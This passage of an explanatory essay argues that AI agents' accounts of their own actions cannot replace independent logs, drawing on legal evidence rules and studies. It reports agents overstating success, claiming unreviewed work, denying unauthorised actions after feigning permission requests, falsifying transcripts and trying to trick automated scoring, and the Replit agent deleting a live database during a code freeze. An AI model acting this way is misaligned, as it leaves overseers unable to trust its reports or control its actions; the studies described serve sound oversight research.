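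OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, except where the report stated otherwise.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. A human auditor with that sort of connection to the case would normally have to step aside. The researchers reported that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

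The commercial models Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse the logs, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. A company that plans to use AI to examine its logs should therefore test before an emergency whether the model will analyse them, and should preferably choose a model that has no part in the events being logged.

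### Who should keep which log

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out priorities for AI safety research. A companion report lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It places auditability under design and development, along with giving agents traceable identities and no more access than they need. This implies that companies should plan their logs before their agents are running.

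Bengio and colleagues spread responsibility for agents across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, on the grounds that none of them can make an agent reliable and secure alone. For the refund agent, it would be sensible to divide the logging like this:

- The developer of the agent software makes the harness log each tool call before sending it, so that a crash can't erase the attempt, and adds the identifier.
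- The travel company, as the deployer, runs the gateway and stores the logs where the agent can't change them. It also makes sure that it can get the payment company's entries when it needs them.
- If several agents share the work, whoever runs the whole system makes sure that the identifier follows the task from one agent to the next.

The last job is easy to overlook when each agent has a good log of its own. Suppose one agent handles the complaint, decides on the refund, and asks a second agent to pay it. Without a common identifier, the first log ends when the agent hands over the task, and the second begins with a request of unknown origin. If the agents belong to different companies, the companies have to agree on the identifier in advance.

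Chan, Ezell and colleagues had made a related proposal in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They discussed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and how these would work when no single company controls the agents. If someone runs an agent on a home computer, for example, there may be no deployer with a gateway, but the companies that supply the agent with computing power or online services could still record some of what it does. In the refund example, the payment company would have its log even if no one else kept one.

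This would also give those companies a lot of information about people's lives, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues discuss the risks of lost privacy and concentrated power. These risks are a good reason to leave the logs with the separate services and combine them only when there is something to investigate. A shared identifier makes that possible, but it also makes it easier to combine the logs for less legitimate reasons.

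### What outside logs miss about reasons

Neither the payment company's log nor the gateway's records why the agent thought the customer was entitled to a refund. If the agent had misread the cancellation policy, both logs would show a normal refund, and the company could repeat the mistake for months. The company could ask the agent for an explanation, but the answer may not be reliable.

The Hugging Face attack shows that the missing reasons can matter. From the outside, Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their tests. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that this was a less important aim and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. The two explanations suggest different repairs, because hiding the solutions more carefully would have done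 little to stop an attempt to trick the scorer.

The researchers got the better explanation from text that the agents had produced during the attack and that OpenAI's systems had saved, not by asking the agents what they had done. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI hadn't made it available to them. This is a good reason to save a model's reasoning along with its tool calls, where the law and the model's supplier allow it. The saved text is evidence of what the model wrote at the time, though the model may have acted for some other reason.

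A log of what the model read is often just as useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends recording where the content behind an action came from as well as who authorised the action. Suppose the customer never asked for a refund, and the agent found the request in a forwarded email. The harness's input log would contain that email, so an investigator could see that the request came from a stranger even if the model had described it as the customer's.

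An organization can sometimes respond to an incident before it can explain it. By the time Hugging Face first disclosed the attack on it, it had closed the security holes and replaced the affected credentials, but it didn't yet know which model had attacked it. The travel company can recover the extra €180 using only the payment company's log. To stop the agent from paying twice again, it also needs the harness's log, which shows that a five-second limit was one second too short.

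## Why a model's statement about its past actions is not a record

A week after the double refund, an employee of the travel company notices that €180 is missing. The payment company takes days to answer, and the harness's log is a file full of codes. The agent replies at once and in plain English, so the employee asks it whether it refunded booking 7731 twice.

### Where the answer comes from

A model answers a question about its past actions the same way it produces any other text. It processes everything in its context window and calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Issuing a refund, for example, doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so they contain no trace of it. What the model can report about the refund depends on the text that the harness gives it.

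| When the employee asks | What the context window contains | The best answer available |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the same session | Both tool calls, with one timeout and one success | The first attempt timed out but may have gone through |
| In the same session, after the harness has shortened the conversation | A summary such as "refunded €180 for booking 7731" | The summary mentions one refund |
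| In a new session | The system prompt and the question | There is no information about the refund |

A model doesn't always give the best answer available when asked about its past actions. If an employee asks in a new session whether it refunded a customer twice, it might write "No, I issued a single refund of €180" because that is a plausible reply. The employee can't tell from the sentence whether the model read the tool results, read a summary or made the answer up.

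Some products have a memory feature that saves notes from earlier sessions and adds them to the prompt of a new one. An answer based on those notes can't be more complete than the notes themselves. The harness could also let the model search its log, but then the model would be reading a record that the employee could read too.

Within a session, the model also has access to intermediate calculations from its earlier text. These might help it explain an earlier choice, but they are lost when the harness removes that text. The software also usually picks among the likelier tokens partly at random, so the model's answer to the same question can change from one time to the next, unlike a log entry.

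### A later answer is a separate computation

The model computes its answer afresh even if all the original text is still there. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this could mislead an investigator. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model received the whole map at every step. Separately, the researchers asked it questions about the same map, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall.

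In three of the decisions Okcu and colleagues examined, the agent tried to walk into a wall. When they asked the model about those maps, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. An investigator couldn't tell from these answers alone whether the agent had recognised the wall when it chose its move. Each question needs its own pass through the network, and the researchers warn that this may bring out information the original decision didn't use. A question about a wall also directs the model to the wall, which the original task may not have done.

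The model's accuracy also depended on how its answer was obtained. For 33 positions from a set of failures, the model was asked whether the key was next to the agent in each direction. Its single most likely answer was right 67.4% of the time, while the most common of ten answers was right 97.0% of the time.

The three collisions are only illustrations, and the questions were about the map, not the agent's past actions, so applying the finding to self-reports is an inference. It seems a fairly safe one, because a question about last week's refund also starts a new computation, usually with less information. Okcu and colleagues showed the model the same map again, whereas the employee asked about the refund without attaching anything.

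### Reports of actions and reports of reasons

The payment company's log can disprove a model's statement that it issued one refund, but no log entry can confirm the reason given in a statement like "I tried again because the first attempt had failed."

Logs can sometimes rule out an agent's stated reason for an action. If the agent says it followed the cancellation policy, but the harness's log shows that the policy was never in the context window, the explanation is almost certainly wrong. If the policy was there, the explanation may be right, but the log can't show that the policy affected the decision. If the original inputs were logged, the company could run the same request again with a stricter policy to see whether the agent still makes the refund. The result would be useful evidence of how the model tends to behave, but it wouldn't establish what caused the original decision.

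The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives a week later, but it also has limits. Okcu and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off at many points and made it choose a move immediately. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers found a sentence in which the model committed to a move. In all but a handful of these, its preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. A sentence that looks like the moment of decision may therefore come well after the decision.

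The written reasoning still influenced the model's choice. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model often switched to that move. It always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 95% or more. An investigator should treat saved reasoning as good but possibly incomplete evidence of what influenced a decision.

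### Four premises

The case against relying on self-reports doesn't depend on models being especially unreliable. It goes like this:

1. A required record must let someone who doesn't trust the system settle what happened.
2. A self-report comes from the system in question.
3. The faults that make the record necessary can also corrupt the report.
4. Nobody can check whether a particular report is accurate except by comparing it with something else.

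Therefore, the report can't replace that something else.

The idea that a record must satisfy a sceptic comes more from the purpose of the laws than from their wording. It fits UN Regulation 157 best, since a driver and a car manufacturer may each blame the other. The FDA's requirement that audit trails "independently record" changes has the same aim. Article 12 of the AI Act is less explicit, but under CEN's draft its logs should let an authority verify how a system worked, and an authority shouldn't have to rely on the system's own account. The idea fits internal use less well, because a developer who trusts the agent and wants a rough idea of its morning's work can simply read the summary. "Settle" is also too strong a word, since even three good logs did not establish the reason for the refund. The argument works just as well if a record only has to provide evidence that a sceptic could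 accept.

The harness is usually part of the AI system, so whether its log counts as a self-report depends on which component's behaviour is in dispute. The log is outside evidence of whether the model asked for a refund. It is closer to a self-report on whether the harness stopped waiting too soon, and the gateway's log is better evidence of that. The company still needs the logs if it asks a second model to write the account, because a model that reads only the first model's summary can repeat the first model's mistakes.

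Many of the faults that cause an agent to act wrongly, though not all, also make its report wrong. If the agent confuses two customers with similar names and refunds the wrong one, the same confusion can lead it to report that it refunded the right one. An attacker who hides instructions in an email can tell the model to forward a file and leave that out of its summary. But if the payment company's server is down, the agent can usually report the failure correctly.

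Shared faults also make average accuracy a poor guide. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 refunds, of which 100 go wrong. It reports correctly on all 9,900 normal refunds, but on only 40 of the 100 bad ones. Its reports are 99.4% accurate overall and 40% accurate in the cases that anyone is likely to ask about. (These figures are invented. How often real models misreport their actions is a separate question, which researchers have begun to measure.)

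A reviewer could ask the model the same question ten times and see whether the answers agree. Agreement is some evidence that the model isn't guessing, but ten answers based on the same misleading summary will contain the same mistake. A good track record is better evidence, since if the agent's reports have been right 999 times out of 1,000, the next one is probably right. But calculating that figure requires comparing the reports with records, and the figure gives only a probability that the agent's report about the refund in dispute is right.

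A model's self-report can't replace the record a reviewer would need to check it. The self-report can still be accurate, useful and worth keeping, and it may be the only evidence of some things.

### Three objections

A fair objection is that logs also fail and require trust. Jing's log lost nearly a third of its entries when eight processes wrote to it at once, and the travel company's harness recorded a timeout for a refund that went through. Anyone who relies on a log has to trust the programmers who wrote the logging software and the administrators who have access to the log.

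An imperfect log can still provide a check on a model's statements, as long as its errors have different causes from the model's. Programmers can test logging software with known events, and reviewers can compare a log with another company's log or with a hash held by an outside witness. These advantages mostly disappear if the agent can edit its log, or if the log only copies what the model wrote. In those cases, a company might learn more from the model's own careful report.

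Records would still be necessary if models became more accurate than human witnesses, which may well happen. Businesses started keeping ledgers because a customer who disputes a payment has no reason to accept the cashier's memory, however good it is. Courts do convict people on the word of witnesses, but they hear witnesses alongside documents, and each can expose errors in the other. US federal courts also make witnesses swear to tell the truth, and Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in the text printed for the U.S. House of Representatives, generally lets them testify only to matters they know about personally. A model in a new session has nothing comparable to personal knowledge of last week's refund.

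The objection that a model can read its own tool results is harder to answer. Within the same session, the refund agent's context contains the harness's messages reporting the timeout and the success. If the agent copies them correctly, its account is as accurate as the harness's log.

A model's statement about its past actions is not a record because it is a copy of the harness's log, including errors such as a misleading timeout. The company would still need the original log to check whether the model had copied everything, and it could read that instead. US courts treat human witnesses similarly. If a witness uses a document to refresh their memory while testifying, Federal Rule of Evidence 612 normally entitles the other side to inspect the document and question the witness about it.

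### What remains if the model is perfectly honest

Much of the worry about self-reports concerns models that deceive people. Suppose that problem were solved and a model never wrote anything that conflicted with the information it had. Most of the argument would survive:

| Premise | Honest model | Honest model that also never errs about its past |
|---|---|---|
| The record must work for someone who doesn't trust the system | Holds | Holds |
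| The report comes from the system | Holds | Holds |
| The same faults can corrupt both | Holds for ignorance, misreading and lost text, but not for deception | Fails |
| Checking a report takes something else | Holds | Holds |

An honest answer that mentioned the timeout would have been better for the customer. In a new session, the correct answer would be that the model has no information about what happened, so the employee would still need a record.

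The model in the last column is imaginary, since it would need access to events outside its context window. Even if the company had such a model, it would have to demonstrate this to sceptics by comparing the model's reports with records, and repeat the comparison after each update. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premises about sceptical readers and about checking, while the premise about shared faults explains why checking is worthwhile. If the faults disappeared, the argument would still be valid, but the cost of very detailed logs would be harder to justify.

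### What courts do with accounts made afterwards

Courts have long had to decide when to accept people's accounts of what they did. US federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current hearing and offered as proof of what it asserts, but they make exceptions for some records. The official notes to Rule 803 (govinfo, 2013) attribute the unusual reliability of business records to systematic checking, habits of precision, the business's own reliance on them and the duty to be accurate.

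A related exception covers a record that a witness made of something they can no longer remember well. According to the notes, such a record is reliable because the witness made it while the events were still fresh. By contrast, the exception for statements about a person's current state of mind generally excludes statements of memory offered to prove the thing remembered, because admitting them would leave little of the hearsay rule.

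The best-known case on the difference between a statement and a record concerns a collision at a level crossing in Massachusetts on 25 December 1940. Two days later, the train's driver gave a statement to a railroad manager and a state official. The driver died before the trial, and the railroad tried to use the statement as a business record on the grounds that it regularly took such statements.

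In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), Justice Douglas wrote for the Supreme Court that a railroad's accident statement did not qualify as a business record. Payrolls and bills of lading help to run a railroad, whereas accident statements are mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading". If collecting statements routinely were enough, any company could turn its own version of its accidents into business records.

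The decision has been hard to apply. The court below had gone further and called the driver's statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". The notes express doubt about that test, because the law hadn't traditionally excluded records for being self-serving. A dissenting judge had objected that it would exclude nearly every grocer's account book. Some later courts accepted accident reports that a statute required. The current rule, as reproduced in Crushendo's study guide *Federal Rules of Evidence*, admits records of a regular activity unless the opponent shows that their source or the way they were prepared indicates "a lack of trustworthiness".

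By these standards, the agent's message to the customer resembles an ordinary business record, because it was routine, came seconds after the refund and had nothing to do with a lawsuit. The agent's answer to the employee a week later, when money was missing, looks more like the driver's statement. A model has no job to lose, but the company could word the question or the system prompt in a way that encourages a convenient answer.

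This is only a comparison, because the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to either account. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, and a model isn't a person. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives a practical reason as well. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. (A lawyer could put questions to a chatbot, of course, but every reply would be new text that raised the same doubts.)

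Machine records are easier to introduce in court. The law firm Proskauer explains that Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the accuracy of the process that generated a record, so no outside witness has to authenticate it. One official example is an operating system's automatic log of connected USB devices. Rule 902(14) allows similar certification for copied data, which an expert can match to the original by its hash.

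Authentication establishes that a record is what a party says it is, not that its contents are true. The official note to Rule 902(13) expressly leaves the other side free to argue that the contents are unreliable. Similarly, a hash of the agent's message to the customer wouldn't establish that what the message says is true.

Logs can also be evidence of what didn't happen. If a business regularly records a certain kind of event, Rule 803(7) lets a party use the absence of an entry to prove that no such event occurred. The payment company's log could therefore support a claim that there was no third refund. The absence of a third refund from the agent's account would prove very little, because that account is selective and also left out the first refund.

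### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts have considered a rule, proposed Rule 707, for AI output that a party offers as evidence without an expert witness. If the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person, it would have to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's opinion.

The rule isn't in force and may never be. The Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, published a first version for comment in August 2025, with 1 December 2027 as the earliest possible effective date. In May 2026, the advisory committee on evidence rules decided not to recommend it for the time being. The committee revised the text, but Furman says the new version would need another round of public comment, so the 2027 date now looks unrealistic. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at expert panels on 15 October struggled to distinguish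 AI-generated evidence from the output of ordinary software, and that the committee appeared split. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

The first draft of the rule covered "machine-generated" evidence. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, feared this wording could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. The revised draft covers only systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A harness that records each tool call does none of these, so its log would probably fall outside the rule.

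The model's account of the refund might fall outside it too, because "I issued one refund" states a simple fact and takes no expertise. An AI system's explanation of why it ranked one job applicant above another would be more likely to fall within it. The revised version would normally require an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced that output. Under a draft note, courts would also consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A party that had kept the explanation but discarded the logs would start at a disadvantage.

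### "Log everything you do"

Suppose the travel company tries to get a record cheaply. It adds an instruction to the agent's system prompt: "Log everything you do in activity.log, with the time and the result." On the afternoon of the refund, the (invented) notes and the harness's log look like this:

```
activity.log, written by the model
15:02  Refunded EUR 180 for booking 7731. Success.
15:05  Told customer the refund is complete.

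Harness's log
15:02:04  issue_refund, booking 7731, EUR 180   timeout after 5 s
15:02:12  issue_refund, booking 7731, EUR 180   success
15:02:16  write_file, activity.log, 1 line      success
15:02:19  message to customer                   sent
15:02:23  write_file, activity.log, 1 line      success
```

The instruction has clearly changed the agent's behaviour. Because it is in the context window, it makes the model more likely to write notes, and it may also make the agent work more methodically. But the model still determines when to write a note and what to put in it. Here it left out the timeout, presumably because the second attempt had worked. It also has no clock of its own, so without a time from the harness it had to guess, and its second guess was off by nearly three minutes. A malicious email could instruct the agent to stop taking notes, and the agent can edit the file at any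 time.

The harness logged an event each time the model wrote a note. If it also saved the text, the company can prove what the model wrote at 15:02:16, but that doesn't make the note true. The notes to Rule 803 describe the same problem with police reports, where the officer is in the harness's position and a bystander is in the model's. The officer may accurately record the bystander's story as part of the job, but the bystander has no duty to report it, so most courts have refused to treat the story as a business record.

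Such notes seem unlikely to satisfy Article 12, which requires a system that is capable of recording events. A provider could hardly demonstrate that capability if a model might skip an entry at any time. The provider might still argue that the notes are automatic because no human writes them, and that the Article doesn't say which component must do the recording. But Douglas' objection to the railroad also applies here, since an instruction to take notes makes them regular but no more independent.

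The notes are still useful. They can help the agent continue a long task after the harness has shortened the conversation, or help a colleague take over. They can also include reasons that the other logs lack. If the model had written "first attempt timed out, trying again" at 15:02:10, the company would have a reason written before anyone knew about the double payment, and so less likely to be influenced by hindsight. Like the agent's summaries, the notes can also be checked against the other logs.

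The idea would work better if the company changed the software instead of the prompt. The harness could require a short reason with every refund request, reject any request without one, and save the reason beside the action with a timestamp from its own clock. The model could then no longer omit the reason or change it later, although it could still give a wrong one.

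## How accurate models' reports of their own actions are

The refund agent's notes left out a timeout. A report can also mislead by claiming work the agent never did or denying something it did. In 2026, researchers measured how often each of these happens. They mostly studied coding agents, because the harness logs the files an agent opens and the commands it runs, so researchers can check the agent's report against the log. A sceptic would still need records even if a model were very accurate, but its accuracy affects how far a company can rely on its reports in everyday work.

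### What reports leave out

When a coding agent finishes a task, the developer usually reads a short final message and perhaps skims the changed code. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the agent's work these messages cover. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls in total.

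The study defines omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

```
omission = 1 - (actions that a claim refers to / all actions in the log)
```

A language model split each report into separate claims. Simple rules then matched claims to actions, for instance when both named the same file, and a model handled the claims that the rules couldn't place. In the 5,115 sessions that had both a usable report and a log, the reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the actions.

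Much of that figure reflects how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so "I updated the date format in all twelve files" would count as covering one. A session with 59 actions and four claims would therefore score at least 55/59, or 0.93, even if all four claims were true and well chosen. A report is not dishonest just because it is short, and few developers would want to read a list of 59 actions.

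In a second test, which better shows what the reader loses, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They compared the list with the log using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the list misses actions or includes ones that never happened. The average was 0.202, so the lists matched the logs poorly. The researchers had told the model not to add steps just because a competent agent would probably have taken them. A human developer would assume that the agent had read a file before editing it, so might do somewhat better.

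A report that leaves a lot out isn't much of a warning sign, because omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (correlation 0.55). This measure is coarse because a typical report contains only four claims, and it doesn't show that the reports were wrong about results.

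Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but they draw no conclusion because the measure failed validation. They had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its judgements by hand. The model and the human reader agreed only 56% of the time. The model accepted 37 claims that the human rejected, and rejected 7 that the human accepted. A company that plans to have a model compare its agents' reports with their logs should first check a sample of the model's judgements by hand.

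In one hand-checked example, an agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files for text and had never run a test.

### Claims of work not done

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by asking a narrower question in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They told agents to review a set of files, then used the log to check whether the agents had opened them all.

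Smyth and colleagues ran each of 12 models 20 times on each of five tasks: preparing a planning brief from a software team's backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security problems, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The files for each task fitted in every model's context window. The prompts didn't encourage cheating, and they included a request for the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

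The test for opening a file was lenient. If one line found only in that file reached the model, even through a search, the file counted. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Another model then read each final report, along with a list of the missed files, and classified how the agent had described its coverage:

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
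|---|---|---|
| A complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| An incomplete review | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it claims the review was complete or doesn't mention the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of these reports were misleading, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Not mentioning a gap is more serious here than in an ordinary summary because the prompt had asked about scope.

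The models misled in different ways. In 54 of its 82 incomplete runs, Grok 4.6 did not mention that its review was incomplete, and in 8 it falsely claimed a complete review. Claude Opus 5 always reported its coverage, but the report was false in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Which model seems more honest depends on how serious one considers omissions compared with false statements.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to keep looking.

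In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to divide the files among several helper agents or prohibited them from doing so. Agents with helpers were more likely to open every file. When they still missed some, 83% to 100% of their reports were misleading, depending on the model.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. The researchers used only five tasks and made them demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

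*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents, suggests that claims of success deserve the most suspicion. In its building and optimisation tasks, nine final reports lacked support in the record, and all nine had claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Thirty reports is a small sample, but it makes sense to check claims of success first.

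### False reports in everyday sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions in which developers used agents for their own work, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat. It looked for "misalignment episodes", breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A language model found 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the conversations supported. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

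The agent reported inaccurately on its own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, it said that something worked or was finished, and the developer replied that this was untrue.

The 23% figure for false reports is a share of episodes, not of sessions, and a session can contain several episodes or none. If ten sessions produce eight episodes, two of which involve a false report, that is 25% of the episodes but only one or two of the ten sessions. An episode can also have more than one label. In over a quarter of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also violated an explicit instruction.

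Inaccurate self-reporting was recorded in at most about 18% of sessions, even if each of the roughly 3,640 episodes came from a different session. The true rate of false reports could be higher, because Tang and colleagues counted only cases where the developer objected in the conversation. Their count leaves out cases where the developer believed a false report or fixed the code without objecting.

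Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but total episodes per user message fell over the same period, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at describing what they had done.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports, or 37.24%. Tang and colleagues' figures can't be used to calculate a rate per report. The 435 reports covered completed or attempted work and came from 500 randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions, with one report taken from each session where possible. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another checked the result.

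"Unfaithful" here covers both claims that the records contradict and claims that go beyond what the records establish, so some unfaithful claims may be true. A report with one unfaithful claim may also contain many accurate ones.

Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims to find out what agents get wrong. The claims came from cases where a user had challenged the agent's report and the agent had admitted the problem. Agents had overstated their success in 69.3% of these claims and misstated which actions they took, or when, in only 3.8%.

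In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had completed all of those steps, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong branch, so the changes never reached the pull request (a proposal to add code to a project) that the user wanted updated. Someone reading a log of successful commands would have caught the mistake only by noticing the destination.

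Agents therefore seem much better at reporting what they did than what they achieved. The difference may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because a user is more likely to notice that a program is broken than that the agent never ran a command it reported running.

Yang and colleagues also built a tool on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%. Automatic checking can therefore work reasonably well, provided that the log exists and someone has tested the checker. (The researchers tested it against their own labels, so other reviewers might score it differently.)

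All three studies of everyday sessions use SWE-chat, so their samples overlap. They also cover only coding, where a developer can often see within minutes that something doesn't work. The same rates may not apply to systems that handle refunds or job applications.

### Denying an unauthorised action

Failing to check its work may explain why an agent exaggerates its success, but it is a weaker explanation when an agent breaks a rule it has just read and then reports that it didn't. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested for such false reports using simulated tools and pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, one fact, such as a message from a data owner, determined whether the agent was allowed to take a particular action. The test environment logged the agent's actions, and another model compared the agent's final report with that log.

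They tested four models with downloadable weights. The results below are for agents that had already read the fact that made the action unauthorised:

| Model | Episodes in which the agent took the action anyway | False reports among those that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% |
| Muse | 3% | 71% |

Even for Muse, only about 2% of episodes ended with a false report of an unauthorised action, but these are the cases where investigators most need an accurate account.

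The false reports often followed the same pattern. The agent took the action, then asked for permission as if it hadn't. When someone refused, it reported that the refusal had kept it from completing the task. Both the person who refused and the person who read the report would think the safeguards had worked.

In 1,081 further violations, reports were false 70% of the time if the agent had asked for permission afterwards and 8% of the time if it hadn't. Part of that gap comes from differences between the models, since Muse often asked afterwards and misreported about 70% of its violations whether it asked or not. After adjusting for the model and the type of task, Fayyazi and colleagues found that false reports were 2.8 times as likely when the agent asked afterwards.

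Giving an agent an accurate log doesn't ensure that it reports its actions accurately. In one experiment, the true activity log was inserted into the context just before the agent wrote its report. Among cases where the agent had asked for permission after acting, this reduced the share of false reports only from 80% to 71%.

Fayyazi and colleagues call these reports lies and say that the agents knew the truth. The experiment does show that the agents had the facts in their context, but it is less clear why they wrote something else. A model might, for example, give too much weight to the most recent message, which was the refusal. A company relying on the report would be misled in either case.

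The tools were simulated, and the models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In validation tests, the judging model was also wrong about one in ten of the reports it labelled false. Larger models can misreport their actions too, though, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts.

### The Replit database

A false report can also make the damage sound worse than it is. In July 2025, an AI agent from the online coding platform Replit deleted the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

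Lemkin wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that Replit's assistant reported that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He later wrote that "the rollback did work". The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that explicitly covers database changes.

Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. The accounts differ on how the recovery worked but agree that the agent was wrong to say it was impossible.

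The agent could have known from its context that it had deleted a database, but it couldn't tell from its own commands whether Replit still stored an earlier version. A good answer would have been that it didn't know. Finding out required trying the rollback or checking Replit's list of saved versions. A user who believed the agent might have started to rebuild the data by hand.

This is a single case, known mostly from the customer's posts, and it is hard to tell why the agent gave that answer without seeing its log. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes that don't depend on the agent giving more accurate answers: automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback systems, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

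### Descriptions of their own habits

An auditor might ask an agent what it usually does, such as whether it asks the customer for missing details or fills them in itself. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to questions like this with their observed behaviour.

Song and colleagues first ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks. A judging model labelled the models' behaviour on 23 dimensions, such as when they asked the user questions and how they handled conflicting requirements. Song and colleagues then asked 14 of the models to choose the description that best fitted their typical behaviour on each dimension. They asked each question ten times and shuffled the options.

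On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the dimensions, compared with 33.3% for random choice. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was barely better than chance, at 34.8%. Some of the mismatches may be labelling errors, since the judging model agreed with human labels about 84% of the time.

The correct answers may not reflect much self-knowledge either. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests. Their predictions were just as good when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The one reliable effect of asking a model about itself was that its predictions became more flattering.

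A model's description of its habits may reflect what AI agents usually do, or are supposed to do, rather than what it does itself. An auditor would learn more from a sample of the agent's logs.

### Training models to admit failures

Developers can train models to report their actions more accurately. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about what it had done, which OpenAI attributed to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

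OpenAI has also trained models to write a separate confession of where they fell short, and rewarded them for honesty in it (Joglekar et al., 2025). *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman et al., 2026) cites this as an example of an explicitly rewarded channel for reporting. The approach is promising because admitting a failure in the confession need not reduce the model's reward for the task itself. In ordinary training, a model that admits failure may score worse than one that hides it.

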